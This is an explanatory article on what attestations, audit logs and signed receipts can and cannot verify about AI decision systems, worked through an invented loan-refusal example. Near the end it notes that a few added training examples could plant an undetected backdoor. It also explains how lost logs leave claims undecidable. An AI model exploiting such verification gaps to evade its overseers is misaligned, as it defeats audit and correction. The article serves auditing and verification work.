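# What attestations about AI decision systems can verify: inputs, policies and internal reasoning

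## What an attestation is, and the parts of an automated decision

An attestation is a statement, signed by a person or a machine, that some claim holds. Its readers did not witness what it describes. Accountants write attestations about internal controls and compliance with laws, and computers produce them about the software they have loaded. Organisations that use AI to decide on loans, insurance claims or job applications now make similar statements about which data went in, which rules applied, which model ran, and why the answer came out as it did. An outsider can check some of these statements fairly easily, but there is no agreement on what checking the others would involve.

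### One loan refusal

In an invented example, a loan applicant tells a bank that they earn 52,000 a year and pay 1,950 a month on debts. The bank's system retrieves version 12 of its lending policy, which requires a refusal if debt payments exceed 43% of income. The applicant's monthly income is 52,000 / 12, or about 4,333, so their debt payments are 1,950 / 4,333 = 45% of income. A language model receives the application and the policy and writes an assessment. A program called a software gate then checks the result against the policy, and an officer signs it off. The applicant receives a refusal with reasons.

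The data, model, prompts, rules, software and human approval together make up the decision system. The bank could sign statements about at least six aspects of it:

- Inputs: the system received an income of 52,000 and payments of 1,950, and worked from those figures.
- Policy and controls: version 12 was in force, the gate ran, and an officer approved the result. (A control is any mechanism that enforces or checks a policy.)
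- Model and computation: one particular model produced the assessment from one particular prompt.
- Completeness of the record: the bank's log contains every application it decided that month.
- Reasons given: the debt ratio really was why the bank refused.
- The inside of the model: while it computed, the model weighed the debt ratio and gave no weight to, say, the applicant's postcode.

One of these can easily be true without another. If the applicant earns 60,000 but mistyped the figure, the record accurately shows what was entered, but the true debt ratio is 39%, which would have passed. The gate may have run on every application in the log, while a hundred applications never reached the log. The refusal letter might cite the debt ratio and get the arithmetic right, even though the model's assessment depended on the postcode and only the gate used the ratio.

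IT auditors already draw part of this distinction. A 2026 article from ISACA, their professional association, lists what an audit trail for an AI system should show: who or what made the request, which data the system retrieved and whether that use was authorised, which controls were in force, and which model, configuration and data snapshot were active. The article's example is an internal assistant that correctly answers an employee's question about executive pay, although the employee has no right to see the data. A log of the prompt and the answer would not show the problem, and ISACA calls such a log a transcript rather than an audit trail. The article also argues that none of this requires full interpretability of the model. That seems right for inputs, controls and the identity of the model, but such an audit trail may not contain the reason the bank refused an applicant.

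### Two meanings of the word

In accounting, attestation needs two parties. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, defines their roles in *AT Section 101*. A responsible party, here the bank, makes an assertion, which is a declaration that some subject matter conforms to stated criteria. An independent accountant, called the practitioner, gathers evidence and reports on the assertion or on the subject matter. The bank might assert that from July to September its system declined every application over the 43% limit. The accountant could then sample applications, recalculate the ratios, test the gate and give a conclusion at one of two levels of confidence. The accountant cannot also be the responsible party, and the bank cannot base its assertion solely on the accountant's work.

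One variant does not require an assertion. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard, distinguishes attestation engagements, in which someone other than the practitioner measures the subject matter against the criteria, from direct engagements, in which the practitioner measures it. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reported a similar change in US rules, which introduced a "direct examination" in which the client need not measure anything or supply a written assertion but must still acknowledge responsibility for the subject matter. This could suit a bank with no staff able to evaluate its own language model.

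Accountants have only begun to apply any of this to AI. *A new frontier*, a November 2025 article in the Journal of Accountancy, describes a field with no comprehensive framework of criteria and no settled name for the service. In the article, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware avoided "AI audit" and called the product an "evaluation report", because "assurance" is in many cases a regulated term. The general US attestation standards are under revision, but the two new subject-specific sections in the February 2026 proposal both concern sustainability reporting, according to the Journal's *Proposed attestation changes*.

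In computing, remote attestation is a machine's hardware-signed statement of which program it has loaded, which others can check from a distance. Its common vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published the document in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It is an informational document that has the IETF's consensus but is not on the standards track.

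A protected component inside the machine measures the software, typically by computing a short fingerprint of it, and signs the result. The machine is the Attester and the signed measurements are its Evidence. A Verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with known-good Reference Values under an appraisal policy, and issues an Attestation Result. A Relying Party uses that result to decide, for example, whether to send the machine confidential data. In the loan example, the server running the language model would be the Attester, a checking service that the regulator trusts would be the Verifier, and the regulator would be the Relying Party.

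Evidence can be stale, so the Verifier may send an unpredictable number, a nonce, for the Attester to sign along with its measurements. A correct reply shows that the Attester signed it after the Verifier generated the nonce. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, read-only startup code measures the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel, but nothing measures the startup code. To trust that code, the Verifier usually relies on an Endorsement, a statement in which the manufacturer vouches for the device. A successful check therefore shows that the machine is in a good state "for some value of 'good'", as Birkholz and colleagues write, and somebody still has to choose the Reference Values.

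| Role | Accounting | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Under examination | Responsible party, with its assertion | Attester, with its Evidence |
| Examiner | Practitioner | Verifier |
| Benchmark | Criteria | Reference Values and appraisal policy |
| Reader | Intended users | Relying Party |
| Product | Report with a conclusion | Attestation Result |

The PCAOB uses "attester" for the accountant who performs the examination, while RFC 9334, which defines the RATS architecture, uses it for the machine being examined. The accounting standard also requires the practitioner to be impartial, whereas RATS allows one entity to hold several roles at once. A vendor's announcement that its AI decisions are "attested" therefore may not mean that anyone else examined them.

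### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most technical attestations use the same few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls its hash algorithms secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. If someone changes the stated income in the application from 52,000 to 53,000, the application's digest will almost certainly change. An auditor who has the old digest can then detect the edit, but can't tell from the digest alone what was changed.

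A digital signature ties a digest to a key. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has a secret private key and a corresponding public key that anyone may know. The signer hashes the data and uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the data. If the private key has stayed secret, a valid signature shows that its holder signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the data is true, because a bank can sign an incorrect income figure.

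A commitment binds its maker to some data without revealing it. The maker publishes a value now and can disclose the data later, and anyone can check that the two match. The bank could publish the digest of lending policy version 12 on the day it takes effect. If a dispute arises a year later, the bank can produce the text and the applicant's lawyer can hash it. If the digests match, the text has not changed since the bank published the first one. The match does not show that the system ever applied version 12.

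A plain hash can fail to hide data that is easy to guess. Suppose an outsider knows everything in a loan application except the income and monthly payments. If incomes range from 10,000 to 200,000 in steps of 100, and payments go up to 5,000 in steps of 10, there are fewer than a million combinations, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in seconds to find the match. The usual remedy is to mix a long random number into the data before hashing and disclose that number only when opening the commitment. Commitments also matter for more complex methods, such as trusted execution environments (hardware-isolated areas that can sign for the code they run) and zero-knowledge proofs (proofs that a computation on hidden data was done correctly).

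### A receipt, field by field

*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) combines a hash and a signature in a small record of a single call to a language model. It is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can write an Internet-Draft, and according to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, drafts have no formal status. The current version, by Anya Chueayen of the Dublin company Aqta Technologies, is dated 8 August 2026 and expires on 9 February 2027. The draft is useful here because it is short and Chueayen is unusually frank about its limits.

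The issuer, the system that produces the receipt, operates between the caller and the company that provides the model. It hashes the incoming request, fills in the fields, arranges them in a fixed order so that everyone derives the same bytes, and signs the result. A receipt has twelve required fields. Six are administrative: a version number, identifiers for the receipt, the call and the organisation, the issuer's public key, and the signature. Another holds an estimate of costs prevented, which Chueayen excludes from the security claim and advises new issuers to set to zero. The other five are substantive, and the loan refusal shows how much each one covers.

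`request_hash` is the SHA-256 digest of the request as it arrived, before any redaction. For the bank, the request would be the prompt containing the applicant's figures and the policy text. A regulator with a copy of the prompt can hash it and check whether the result matches `request_hash`. Without a copy, the regulator learns nothing from the digest unless they can guess the prompt. Because the prompt may be guessable, Chueayen tells users to treat the field as potentially personal data.

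The `model` field holds a name supplied by the issuer, such as "gpt-4o" in the draft's sample receipt. Nothing in the receipt connects that name to the program that ran. A related draft by Tsyrulnikov ties each receipt to hardware evidence.

`policy_applied` is a list of policy identifiers, which may be empty. The sample contains one, "budget_guard". The bank could enter "lending-policy-v12", but this would only be a label. The field cannot hold the policy's text, the 43% limit or the result of any test.

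The `outcome` field is the easiest to misread. ALLOWED means the issuer let the request through to the model provider. BLOCKED means it did not, and SUPPRESSED means it held the request back because it detected a runaway loop. PASSED remains as an older synonym for ALLOWED. The receipt for the refused loan would therefore show ALLOWED. The bank's gate and the officer's sign-off come after the model produces its output, so the receipt covers neither. It also has no field for the model's output or even a digest of it, so the bank could replace the model's assessment afterwards and the receipt would still verify.

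`timestamp` is whatever time the issuer chose to write.

To verify a receipt, a checker confirms that the fields are well formed, that the public key inside matches one obtained separately from a trusted source, and that the signature fits the rebuilt bytes. The separate source matters because anyone can generate a key pair and put their own public key in a receipt. A successful check proves that the holder of the private key attested to those fields. Chueayen's non-goals for the format include any claim that a decision was "correct, safe, lawful, or free of model error".

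Chueayen overstated this in the version of 25 July, writing that a verified receipt proves the key holder attested to the fields "at the stated timestamp", and that outsiders could verify "what was decided". Chueayen narrowed both claims in the August version two weeks later. In that version, the signature covers only the stated value of the timestamp, and outsiders can verify only which decision the issuer's key attested to.

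In accounting terms, a receipt is an assertion that no practitioner has examined, but that its maker cannot easily disown later. It is weaker than Evidence in the RATS sense because the issuer describes its own conduct, whereas in RATS one component normally measures another. If an outside company runs the issuing system, the bank at least does not write its own receipts, though it presumably pays the company that does.

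Chueayen also names evidence that would fill some of the gaps. An append-only log that a third party observes, or a timestamp authority, could show when a receipt existed. Hardware attestation could support the claim that the named model ran. To find omitted decisions, someone has to compare the receipts with a record that the issuer does not produce. The bank's outgoing refusal letters could serve as this record if another firm mails them. Chueayen proposes no mechanism for showing that the decision was correct, and places that question outside any evidence format.

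## What makes a claim about a decision system checkable

Whether anyone can check a claim about a decision system depends first on how the claim is worded. A bank can validly sign both a policy number and the sentence "our lending system is fair", so a valid signature doesn't show that a claim is checkable. Under the IAASB's assurance standard, ISAE 3000, an accountant must establish that certain preconditions hold before accepting an engagement. Three of them concern the claim itself: it needs an identifiable subject matter, suitable criteria and obtainable evidence. If a precondition is missing and the client can't supply it, the accountant must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it, in which case the report must not cite the standard.

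### Subject matter, criteria and evidence

The subject matter is whatever the practitioner measures, and it must allow consistent measurement. The refusals that the bank sent from July to September qualify because someone can list them and recompute each debt ratio, but the bank's "responsible attitude to lending" does not. According to the IAASB, a subject matter that is inappropriate for reasonable assurance, the higher of its two levels, is also inappropriate for limited assurance.

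Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement. Suitable ones have five characteristics:

- Relevance: they help the intended readers make decisions. A regulator deciding whether to investigate the bank would learn little from a benchmark for the gate's response time.
- Completeness: they omit nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. If officers can override the gate, a benchmark that covers only the gate is incomplete. (The completeness of a record is a separate matter.)
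- Reliability: different practitioners get reasonably consistent results. The 43% limit passes only if the policy defines income. Someone who earns 5,000 a month before tax, takes home 4,000 and pays 1,950 on debts has a ratio of either 39% or 49%.
- Neutrality: they don't bias the result. A bank that picked its reporting period after seeing which months looked best would fail here.
- Understandability: the intended readers can follow the result. A threshold on some internal score of the model would mean nothing to most applicants.

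The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. Practitioners may normally presume that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised expert body issued them through a transparent process and they are relevant to the report's readers. The bank may also write its own criteria, but these are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead readers.

The practitioner must also expect to be able to get the evidence. If the bank deletes prompts after 30 days, an accountant who arrives in October cannot examine the prompts from July. Evidence is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive", so the standard does not require certainty.

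### The four parts of an auditable claim

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapted these preconditions to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, for example by sending emails. They call a claim auditable when its maker has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
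3. the records that would settle it, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

The policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. The definition includes who writes the records because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. The claim "Our agent is safe" can't be checked against any log because it doesn't specify a policy, actions, a period or records.

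Their worked example, invented for teaching, starts with a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email". The rewritten claim is that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant (a recorded permission) before the email goes out. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. Three records would settle the claim: the agent's own log, the log of the authorization server that issues grants, and the mail gateway's delivery log.

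The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It does not cover emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient in a single step. It also does not cover what the approver understood, so P-7 does not guarantee the careful review that a reader might have inferred from "a person approves every external email."

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

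Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that any authenticated action in scope violated the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conformed. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

A single action that violated the policy refutes the claim that every action in scope met it, whatever the other records contain. To support the claim, an auditor needs to establish that each action met the policy and that the list of actions is complete. A log that the audited party writes about itself cannot establish that the list is complete.

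In the email example, the agent's log and the mail gateway both show that the agent sent an email on 6 March. The agent's chat interface had logged a confirmation under the user's account, but the authorization server's log contains no matching grant. The missing grant contradicts the March claim even if the other emails were in order. This finding holds only if the server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued the grant.

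For another email, the firm lost the relevant hour of the server's log while moving its storage. No surviving record shows a grant, but one may have existed. Zhao and colleagues treat that email as undecidable and say that reporting a violation would be an error. A careless or dishonest operator can therefore benefit from losing a log, because the loss turns a possible "contradicted" into "undecidable". As a partial remedy, they say the auditor should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. A reader can also refuse to rely on an operator whose claims are repeatedly undecidable.

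A verdict of "supported" also requires more than a clean audit sample. Accountants often test only some items, and Zhao and colleagues leave sampling aside. Suppose 10 of the bank's 1,000 refusals broke the policy. A random sample of 60 would miss all 10 about 54% of the time.

### Missing fields, and rules that no field can settle

A claim can be uncheckable even if no logs are lost. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check against recorded fields, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior user approval. They prove that if a field required by a policy is absent from every recorded step that could help decide it, the policy is undecidable from that record. They concede that this is not a deep result, but it means that a single omission in a log's design can make a whole class of policies uncheckable,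 however many events the log contains.

If the bank's log has no field for the policy version, even a million entries will not show whether the system applied version 11 or version 12 to a given applicant. The receipts in Chueayen's draft have no field for the model's output, so they cannot show whether that output complied with any rule about what the model may write. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in an IETF working-group draft on authorising agents. Its minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could not show whether an agent followed a rule about who may receive emails.

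Semantic rules depend on what a text means, so adding fields does not help to check them. Zhao and colleagues give the example "discloses no identifying information". An email could omit a client's name, address and account number and still identify the client by mentioning "the mayor's divorce". A log could record that a redaction filter ran and flagged nothing, but the checkable claim would then be about what the filter did, not whether the email identifies the client.

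Semantic rules may still be checkable. The bank could have two trained reviewers check a sample of letters against written guidance and publish how often they agreed. If they nearly always agreed, the guidance might meet the IAASB's reliability test. But the verdict would depend on human judgment, and nobody could recompute it from the log alone.

### Six claims that operators often make

Zhao and colleagues applied their method to six common claims and compared each with guidance current in September 2026, most of it still in draft.

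| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records whose identifiers match the model, tool definitions and system controls in force | Whether documentation of the model covers the system's controls |
| "Every external action is logged." | A two-way match between the log and an independent record | Actions that bypassed every recorded path |
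| "A person approves every external transmission." | A user-approved grant that covers each transmission and its details, valid when it ran | What the approver understood; legal responsibility |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text and version in force, evaluated on the action and approval records | Semantic rules |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a record the agent does not write | Proof that the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
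| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | Named versions, a trivial baseline for each data source, and a repeat run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

Over-privilege in the last row means that an agent has more permissions than its task needs. To show why the baseline matters, Zhao and colleagues reran part of their own benchmark, which covers 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A combination of five detection rules scored 0.654 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. A rule that flags every configuration scored 0.601. The detection rules beat it on four sources and fell just below it on the other two. A buyer told only that the detector scores 0.65 would have accurate information but could easily overestimate how well it works.

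The authors have not tested the method as a whole. They suggest testing it by planting known violations, deleting fields or whole records, and counting the correct and incorrect verdicts.

### Three loose statements, rewritten

The bank in the loan example might say that its system is fair, that every refusal followed policy, and that the model weighed only relevant factors. The checkable versions below and the details of the bank's policy are invented.

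| Loose statement | Checkable version | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Our system is fair." | From July to September, no listed group's approval rate was below 80% of the highest group's rate. | Other meanings of fairness; treatment of individuals; people who never applied |
| "Every refusal followed policy." | Every refusal sent from July to September went to an applicant whose recorded figures met a ground for refusal in version 12. | Approvals that broke the policy; wrong inputs; whether the policy is a good one |
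| "The model weighed only relevant factors." | In 2,000 test applications, changing only the postcode never changed the model's recommendation. | Other factors; untested applications; what happened inside the model |

A claim that a system is fair can be checked only after someone chooses a measure of fairness. Laws sometimes supply a starting point. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires "bias audits" of hiring algorithms, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) derives audit criteria from that law. But one measure can miss unfairness that another would catch. Suppose the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 500 of 1,000 in another. The second rate is 83% of the first, so the bank passes. An auditor could also correctly calculate from the same log that, among applicants within the 43% limit, the bank refused about 5% of the first group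 and 15% of the second.

Rewriting the statement about refusals exposes a gap in the policy. The bank must refuse applicants whose ratio is over 43%, but the policy doesn't say when it may refuse others, so a refusal at 39% would break no rule. The claim is worth checking only if version 12 also lists the permitted grounds for refusal, such as a ratio over 43%, missing documents or a recent default. It could then be checked against the bank's decision log and a list of refusal letters from the firm that mails them. One authenticated refusal without a permitted ground would contradict the claim. Refusing the applicant who mistyped their income would still count as correct, because the claim covers only the recorded figures.

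The statement about the model is hard to rewrite in a checkable form. An auditor could check that the prompt contained only approved factors, but the model might still infer the applicant's neighbourhood from the name of an employer. The postcode test in the table is a closer substitute because it examines how the model behaves. But it covers only the postcode, and if the 2,000 applications are a random sample, finding no effect in them still leaves room, at 95% confidence, for an effect in up to 0.15% of applications.

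Neither substitute describes what the model weighed. Even if the bank gave an auditor every number the model computed, the auditor would still need criteria for judging from those numbers whether the model gave weight to a factor. Without such criteria, two competent auditors could choose different methods and reach different answers, so the claim cannot be checked.

### Who supplies the criteria

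A 2025 report on AI assurance by two professional accounting bodies, CPA Canada and its US counterpart, the AICPA, named the lack of suitable criteria as a prominent problem, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. Trustworthy AI often requires explainability, interpretability and fairness, but without suitable criteria any conclusion about these qualities is open to individual interpretation. The report also noted that many AI systems change, so evidence from one date may not apply later. It suggested that the responsible party or the party commissioning the work could select the criteria. It also urged accountants to help develop them, according to Sibayan (2025), in *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap*.

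The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on new criteria for SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy (*AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast notice from the accounting firm KPMG, says the changes are expected to cover emerging technologies such as AI. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification for AI systems and agents. New SOC 2 criteria would probably help most with claims about controls, but they seem unlikely to settle what "fair" means for a lender.

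### Narrow claims and important ones

One objection is that the method favours claims that are easy to check over claims that matter. A bank that has to be precise may publish "the gate ran on every logged application" and leave out fairness. Readers may then take the certificate as approval of the whole system. Commercial pressure has a similar effect. In the Journal of Accountancy, Supkis Cheek described a "scope negotiation" that begins with the vendor considering its own risks, and predicted many narrow, industry-specific criteria if the US does not set standards soon.

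Under the IAASB's standard, a practitioner may report on one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, but the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. The practitioner should also consider whether the chosen part meets readers' needs, whether the client has left out less favourable parts, and whether the client wants to associate the practitioner's name with the subject inappropriately. These safeguards apply to practitioners working under the standard, but not to a vendor that signs its own receipts.

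The objection is right about incentives, but it is a poor reason to keep the loose wording. No log could show that "Our system is fair" is false, so the statement protects applicants less than even a crude comparison of approval rates. A better remedy is to publish the original statement next to the checkable one and list what the rewriting dropped. The worksheet from Zhao and colleagues has entries for both the original claim and what still cannot be checked. It also matters who picks the measure. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if its intended users helped select the criteria. The bank could therefore let the regulator choose the fairness measure before anyone computes the approval rates.

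## Claims about inputs: which data the system received and used

When a bank says "We refused the loan on the basis of verified income data", it makes at least five claims: it recorded a certain figure as the input, the figure came from the source the bank names, the model received nothing else, the figure was true, and the figure affected the outcome. Proving one of these claims often provides little evidence for the others.

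Suppose the bank stops relying on the income that applicants type in. Instead, it asks the employer's payroll company, which replies with a signed statement that the applicant earns 52,000 a year.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The bank recorded 52,000 as the input. | A signed hash of the request | The model may have received a different request |
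| The figure came from the payroll company. | The company's signature, tied to this application and with an expiry time | A stolen key; errors in the company's file |
| The model received nothing else. | A closed input channel that records everything sent | What the model learned in training |
| The figure was true. | A check outside the system, such as recent salary deposits | Errors that both sources share |
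| The figure affected the outcome. | Re-runs with a changed figure | Chance variation; other inputs that carry the same information |

### A signed figure can be wrong

Now suppose the applicant's salary rose to 56,000 last month and the payroll company has not updated its file. The true monthly income is 56,000 / 12, or about 4,667, so the true debt ratio is 1,950 / 4,667 = 41.8%. This is below the 43% limit, so the application should pass. The system uses the old salary of 52,000, calculates a ratio of 45% and refuses the application. Every cryptographic check still passes, including those on the request's hash and the payroll company's signature, and the gate applied the limit correctly.

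*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a system in which an AI agent must collect signed evidence from several authorities before it acts. Each signed statement includes an expiry time and an identifier issued for one particular action, so the bank couldn't reuse another applicant's statement, or last year's. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the check establishes only that the source signed the statement. A compromised source or a leaked key undermines even that. The facts can also change between the check and the action, a risk that the expiry time limits but doesn't remove. The expiry time doesn't help with the stale payroll file, because the company can sign a month-old salary today and the statement will look current.

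Source signatures are still useful because the bank can't alter the figure undetected and the applicant knows which company to challenge. Signatures can also make some private checks possible. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that depend on outside answers, such as human judgments or web lookups. It proves that, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, zero-knowledge proofs can't cover all such computations. They can if the outside source signs each answer. In principle, the bank could then prove, without revealing the applicant's income, that it calculated the ratio from a signed income figure, though that figure could still be wrong.

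Checking whether the figure is true requires evidence from outside the system, from a source independent of the original one. A tax form that the payroll company generated from the same file would repeat any error in that file.

### Whether the model received anything else

A request hash covers one request, so it doesn't rule out a second request that included the applicant's postcode, or extra instructions that another component added after hashing. Chueayen's format computes the request hash before any redaction, so even in an honest receipt, the hash may not match the text that reached the model.

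To support the claim that the model received nothing else, the bank has to block every other input. It could run the model with no internet access, no tools and no memory of earlier conversations, and send every request through one component that records it. An auditor can inspect that configuration, and remote attestation can help show that it was the one running. If the system retrieves documents, the log should also cover the ones that never reached the model. ISACA's list of what an audit trail should show includes data that the system filtered out or denied.

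### Leaving an attribute out

Banks often want to make a negative claim, such as "we did not use the applicant's ethnic group". This one has an exact definition. Write a for the attribute, x for all the other inputs and f(x, a) for the system's output. The system does not use the attribute if

f(x, a) = f(x, a')

for every x and every pair of values a and a'. In words, changing the attribute while holding everything else fixed never changes the result.

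Withholding the attribute guarantees this. If the system receives only x, its output is some function g(x), so f(x, a) = g(x) = f(x, a'). If the model's answers vary at random, the same argument applies to the probability of each answer. The proof requires no knowledge of the model's internals and covers every possible application, which testing cannot do. An auditor only has to confirm that the attribute was absent and the input channel was closed.

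But the definition holds x fixed, and x may contain a proxy, meaning a permitted input that carries information about the attribute. Take two postcodes with 100 applicants each:

| | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First postcode | 80 | 20 | Approve all |
| Second postcode | 20 | 80 | Refuse all |

The bank approves 80% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B, although group was never an input. The equation holds exactly, because changing an applicant's group while keeping their postcode would not change the decision.

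Removing the postcode may not be enough either. In this example, guessing an applicant's group from the postcode alone is right 80% of the time. If a second clue, such as a surname, is equally informative and independent of the postcode within each group, then when both indicate group A, the guess is right 16 times out of 17, or 94%. The payslips and cover letters given to a language model may contain dozens of such clues.

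"We did not use group membership" and "our approval rates are similar across groups" are separate claims, and the second requires someone to have data on group membership. US credit rules partly allow for this by letting lenders use, in a self-test, certain information that they may not use to evaluate an applicant.

Those rules now depend more on the first kind of claim. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements it. The amendments in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allow a statistically sound credit-scoring system to use age as a variable, within limits, but no other protected characteristic. They also remove the "effects test", under which people could challenge neutral policies for their unequal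 results. Neutral criteria now count as discrimination only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected characteristic.

An auditor could easily confirm that the lender in the two-postcode example left group off its list of variables. Emails or meeting minutes are more likely than any log of inputs to show whether the lender chose the first postcode in order to exclude group B. The older approach still applies to many loans. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, unequal results can still support a claim under the Fair Housing Act, which covers credit secured by homes, and state laws are unchanged. The rule may not last, because two organisations sued over it in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of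 Fair Lending Protections*).

### Present in the prompt, or relied on

A language model's context is all the text it receives for one answer, including instructions, the application under review and any retrieved documents. A good log can show that a payslip was in the context, but whether the model relied on the payslip depends on what it would have answered without it.

This has an exact answer for the software gate. With payments of 1,950 a month, the ratio reaches 43% at an income of 1,950 × 12 / 0.43, or about 54,419. The recorded income of 52,000 therefore caused the gate to refuse, and 56,000 would have passed. Nobody can read such a threshold off a language model. The obvious substitute is to run the prompt again without the payslip and compare the answers.

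One re-run shows very little, because a model can give different outputs on identical inputs, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes. Suppose the model recommends refusal 90% of the time and the payslip makes no difference. Two single runs, one with the payslip and one without, will disagree 18% of the time. If removing the payslip instead cuts the refusal rate from 90% to 60%, two single runs will agree 58% of the time and miss the effect. Fifty runs with the payslip and fifty without would usually reveal it.

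If the answers shift over many runs, the payslip's presence affected them for that model, prompt and setting. The model still may not have used the income figure. It may have treated a missing payslip as suspicious, or reacted to a shorter prompt. A cleaner test keeps the payslip and changes the income figure on it from 52,000 to 56,000, though the model may react to the mismatch if the application form still shows 52,000.

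A null result is harder to interpret. If the payslip, the employer's letter and the application form all state the same income, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model relies heavily on income. To detect this, the auditor would have to remove all three together. Ten documents give 1,023 sets to remove, so testing every set soon takes a lot of computation. Feature-attribution methods, which divide the credit among inputs, also have difficulties.

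The auditor also has to specify whether "outcome" means the model's assessment or the bank's decision. At a ratio of 45%, the gate refuses the application regardless of what the model recommends, so the payslip could completely change the model's assessment without changing the bank's decision.

### A law that lists the inputs

California's Senate Bill 1120 specifies what information an AI tool must consider when a health plan uses it to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has the text in *California SB 1120* (2024). The tool must base its determination on the patient's clinical history, the individual circumstances that the requesting provider presents, and other relevant clinical information in the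 patient's record, as applicable. It may not rely solely on a group dataset. State regulators must be able to inspect the tool, and only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary.

These requirements are easier to audit than a general duty to be fair because they cover things that leave records. An auditor could take 200 requests, compare what the tool received with each patient's file, and list the cases where relevant history was missing. If the tool received nothing about the individual patient, it can't have based its determination on that patient's history, and the auditor can establish the breach without looking inside the model. The same bill requires that the tool not discriminate or cause harm, "directly or indirectly". Checking that would require outcome data and an agreed measure.

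The phrase "bases its determination on" refers to the data's influence on the decision. A health plan could send the complete record to a tool that in practice responds only to the diagnosis code, so input logs can prove a breach of this rule but not compliance. To help test compliance, an auditor could re-run the tool with the same diagnosis but different medically important facts in the history, and see whether the recommendation ever changes. A law that required only that the tool receive the history would be easier to audit but would protect patients less.

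### Data the model learned from

A model that never receives an applicant's group may still have learned in training to associate certain postcodes or surnames with default. The bank may therefore also want to make claims about training data, such as "the model did not train on social-media profiles".

Developers often describe training data in a document called a model card, but Otsuka and colleagues note that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches it. Membership inference tests a finished model from the outside to detect whether it trained on a particular record, but research cited in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) found that this method can't reliably confirm or refute that it did. Stronger evidence has to come from records that the developer makes during training.

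*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed an early method. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. The verifier chooses two checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later one. Another test needs less computation and relies on models temporarily memorising data they have just trained on. If the model is no better than usual on a batch of data right after supposedly training on it, the developer probably skipped that batch. The method also derives the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset, so the developer can't choose them to support a false account of the training.

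In experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, the new tests used about 1.3% of the original training compute. But the memorisation test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. The verifier can find it by repeating part of the training, if they pick the right part. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that small additions of data would go undetected, including the few examples needed to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). The verifier also needed access to confidential data and weights.

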